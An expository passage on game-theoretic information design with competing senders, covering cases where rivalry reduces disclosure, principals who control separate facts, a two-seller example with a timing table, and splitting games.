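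The full-disclosure result holds whether senders' experiments are independent or can be coordinated with their rivals'. But each sender needs enough experiments to choose from, and Ravindran and Cui give an example without enough choices in which rivalry reduces information. The prior is 0.5. Sender 1 wins 1 from sender 2 if the final belief is 0.25 or 0.75, sender 2 wins 1 from sender 1 if it is 0.26 or 0.74, and otherwise nobody wins. Each sender can stay silent, split the belief into their own winning pair, or make a nearly uninformative announcement that moves it to 37/76 or 39/76. Alone, either sender would choose their own winning pair. When both are present, both choose the nearly uninformative announcement, because it can move the belief away from the rival's winning values, for example from 0.75 to 0.74. The listeners therefore learn less from two senders than from either one alone.

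Some restrictions on lobbyists do not harm the politician. Suppose two lobbyists can only reveal the truth outright or choose how many people their scientists test. For almost all opposed payoffs, the politician still learns the truth if it affects her decision.

### Principals who control different facts

Each principal above can reveal the whole state, so neither can keep it hidden. In *Long Information Design*, Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022) remove this power by splitting the state into two independent parts and letting each principal disclose information about only one. The principals can also respond to each other. In each period, both may make an announcement and see what the other's announcement reveals. Disclosure ends after the first period in which both stay silent, and a single decision maker then acts.

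Let p and q be the public beliefs about the two parts, and let u(p, q) be the payoff to principal 1, who controls p. Principal 2 controls q and wants this payoff to be low. The value of the game is the function v that solves the Mertens–Zamir equations from repeated games, with u in place of val. Principal 1 stays silent when u is at least v, and otherwise splits p. Principal 2 stays silent when u is at most v, and otherwise splits q.

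Koessler and colleagues prove that if the principals can produce any split, there is an equilibrium in which all disclosure happens in the first period and at most one principal discloses anything. The principal who is unhappy with the current beliefs moves them to points where u equals v, and at those points neither principal has a reason to disclose more.

The main application is a contest between two sellers. Each product is either good or bad for the buyer, who chooses the one more likely to be good and tosses a coin if they are tied. A seller gets 1 for making the sale and −1 for losing it. If the products are good with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, seller 1 is ahead and says nothing. Seller 2 arranges a test that raises the buyer's belief that product 2 is good to 0.4 with probability 3/4 and lowers it to 0 otherwise. The sellers then tie three times out of four and seller 1 wins the rest,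 so seller 1's expected payoff is 1/4. Seller 2 should not go above 0.4, because seller 1 could then respond with a test of their own.

The buyer gains nothing from this test, but would gain from other timings:

| Timing | Seller 1's payoff | Buyer's chance of a good product |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of periods | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Both sellers disclose once, at the same time | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Seller 1 discloses once, then seller 2 | −0.32 | 0.58 |
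| Seller 2 discloses once, then seller 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The payoffs for the last two timings are limits that the sellers can approach but not reach. The seller who speaks last has a large advantage, which forces the other seller to disclose more. In either order, the buyer does as well as if the quality of both products were known.

Timing matters here because each seller can react to the other's results. If each saw only which tests the other had chosen, and the results stayed secret until the end, the game would have the same value under any timing as under simultaneous disclosure.

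### When disclosure can go on without limit

Restricting the available beliefs can prolong the exchange. In another example from Koessler and colleagues, p and q can each be only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Principal 1 gets 1 if p and q are on the same side of 1/2 and 0 if they are on opposite sides.

Suppose both beliefs start at 1/3, so principal 2 is losing. Principal 2 splits q evenly between 0 and 2/3. If q becomes 0, it can no longer change, and principal 1 has won. If q becomes 2/3, the beliefs are on opposite sides, so principal 1 is now losing and splits p between 0 and 2/3. If p becomes 0, principal 2 has won. If p becomes 2/3, the beliefs are on the same side again, and it is principal 2's turn.

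Each announcement ends the contest with probability 1/2, so disclosure eventually stops, but it can outlast any fixed number of periods. It continues beyond ten announcements with probability 1 in 1,024. Let a be principal 1's expected payoff when principal 2 is about to move, and b when principal 1 is about to move. Then a = 1/2 + b/2 and b = a/2, so a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. No equilibrium limits the number of periods in advance, because the available beliefs include no intermediate point where both principals would be content to stop, and a principal who gets ahead therefore gives the rival a reason to respond.

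If both principals control the same state and can disclose it freely, this model also leads to full disclosure. Either principal can force this outcome, so the value is the full-disclosure payoff whether they move once, in turn or indefinitely. The difference from Ravindran and Cui's result therefore comes mainly from what the principals control. Timing affects the value only when one principal can withhold information that the other can't reveal.

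The analysis of separate facts also applies to principals who inform the two players of a matrix game, if u(p, q) is the value of the averaged matrix. In such "splitting games", the players' only moves are splits of beliefs. Tomala explains that researchers first studied these games as a stand-in for repeated games where each player has private knowledge. To approximate the value, one can compute u on a grid of beliefs and look for a table v that agrees with u at the corners and is concave in p and convex in q. Wherever v is above u, it must equal the average of its two neighbours in the p direction, and wherever it is below u, the average of its two neighbours in the q direction. *Splitting games over finite sets* (Koessler, Laclau and colleagues, 2024) develops this method, which finds the value without simulating rounds of disclosure.
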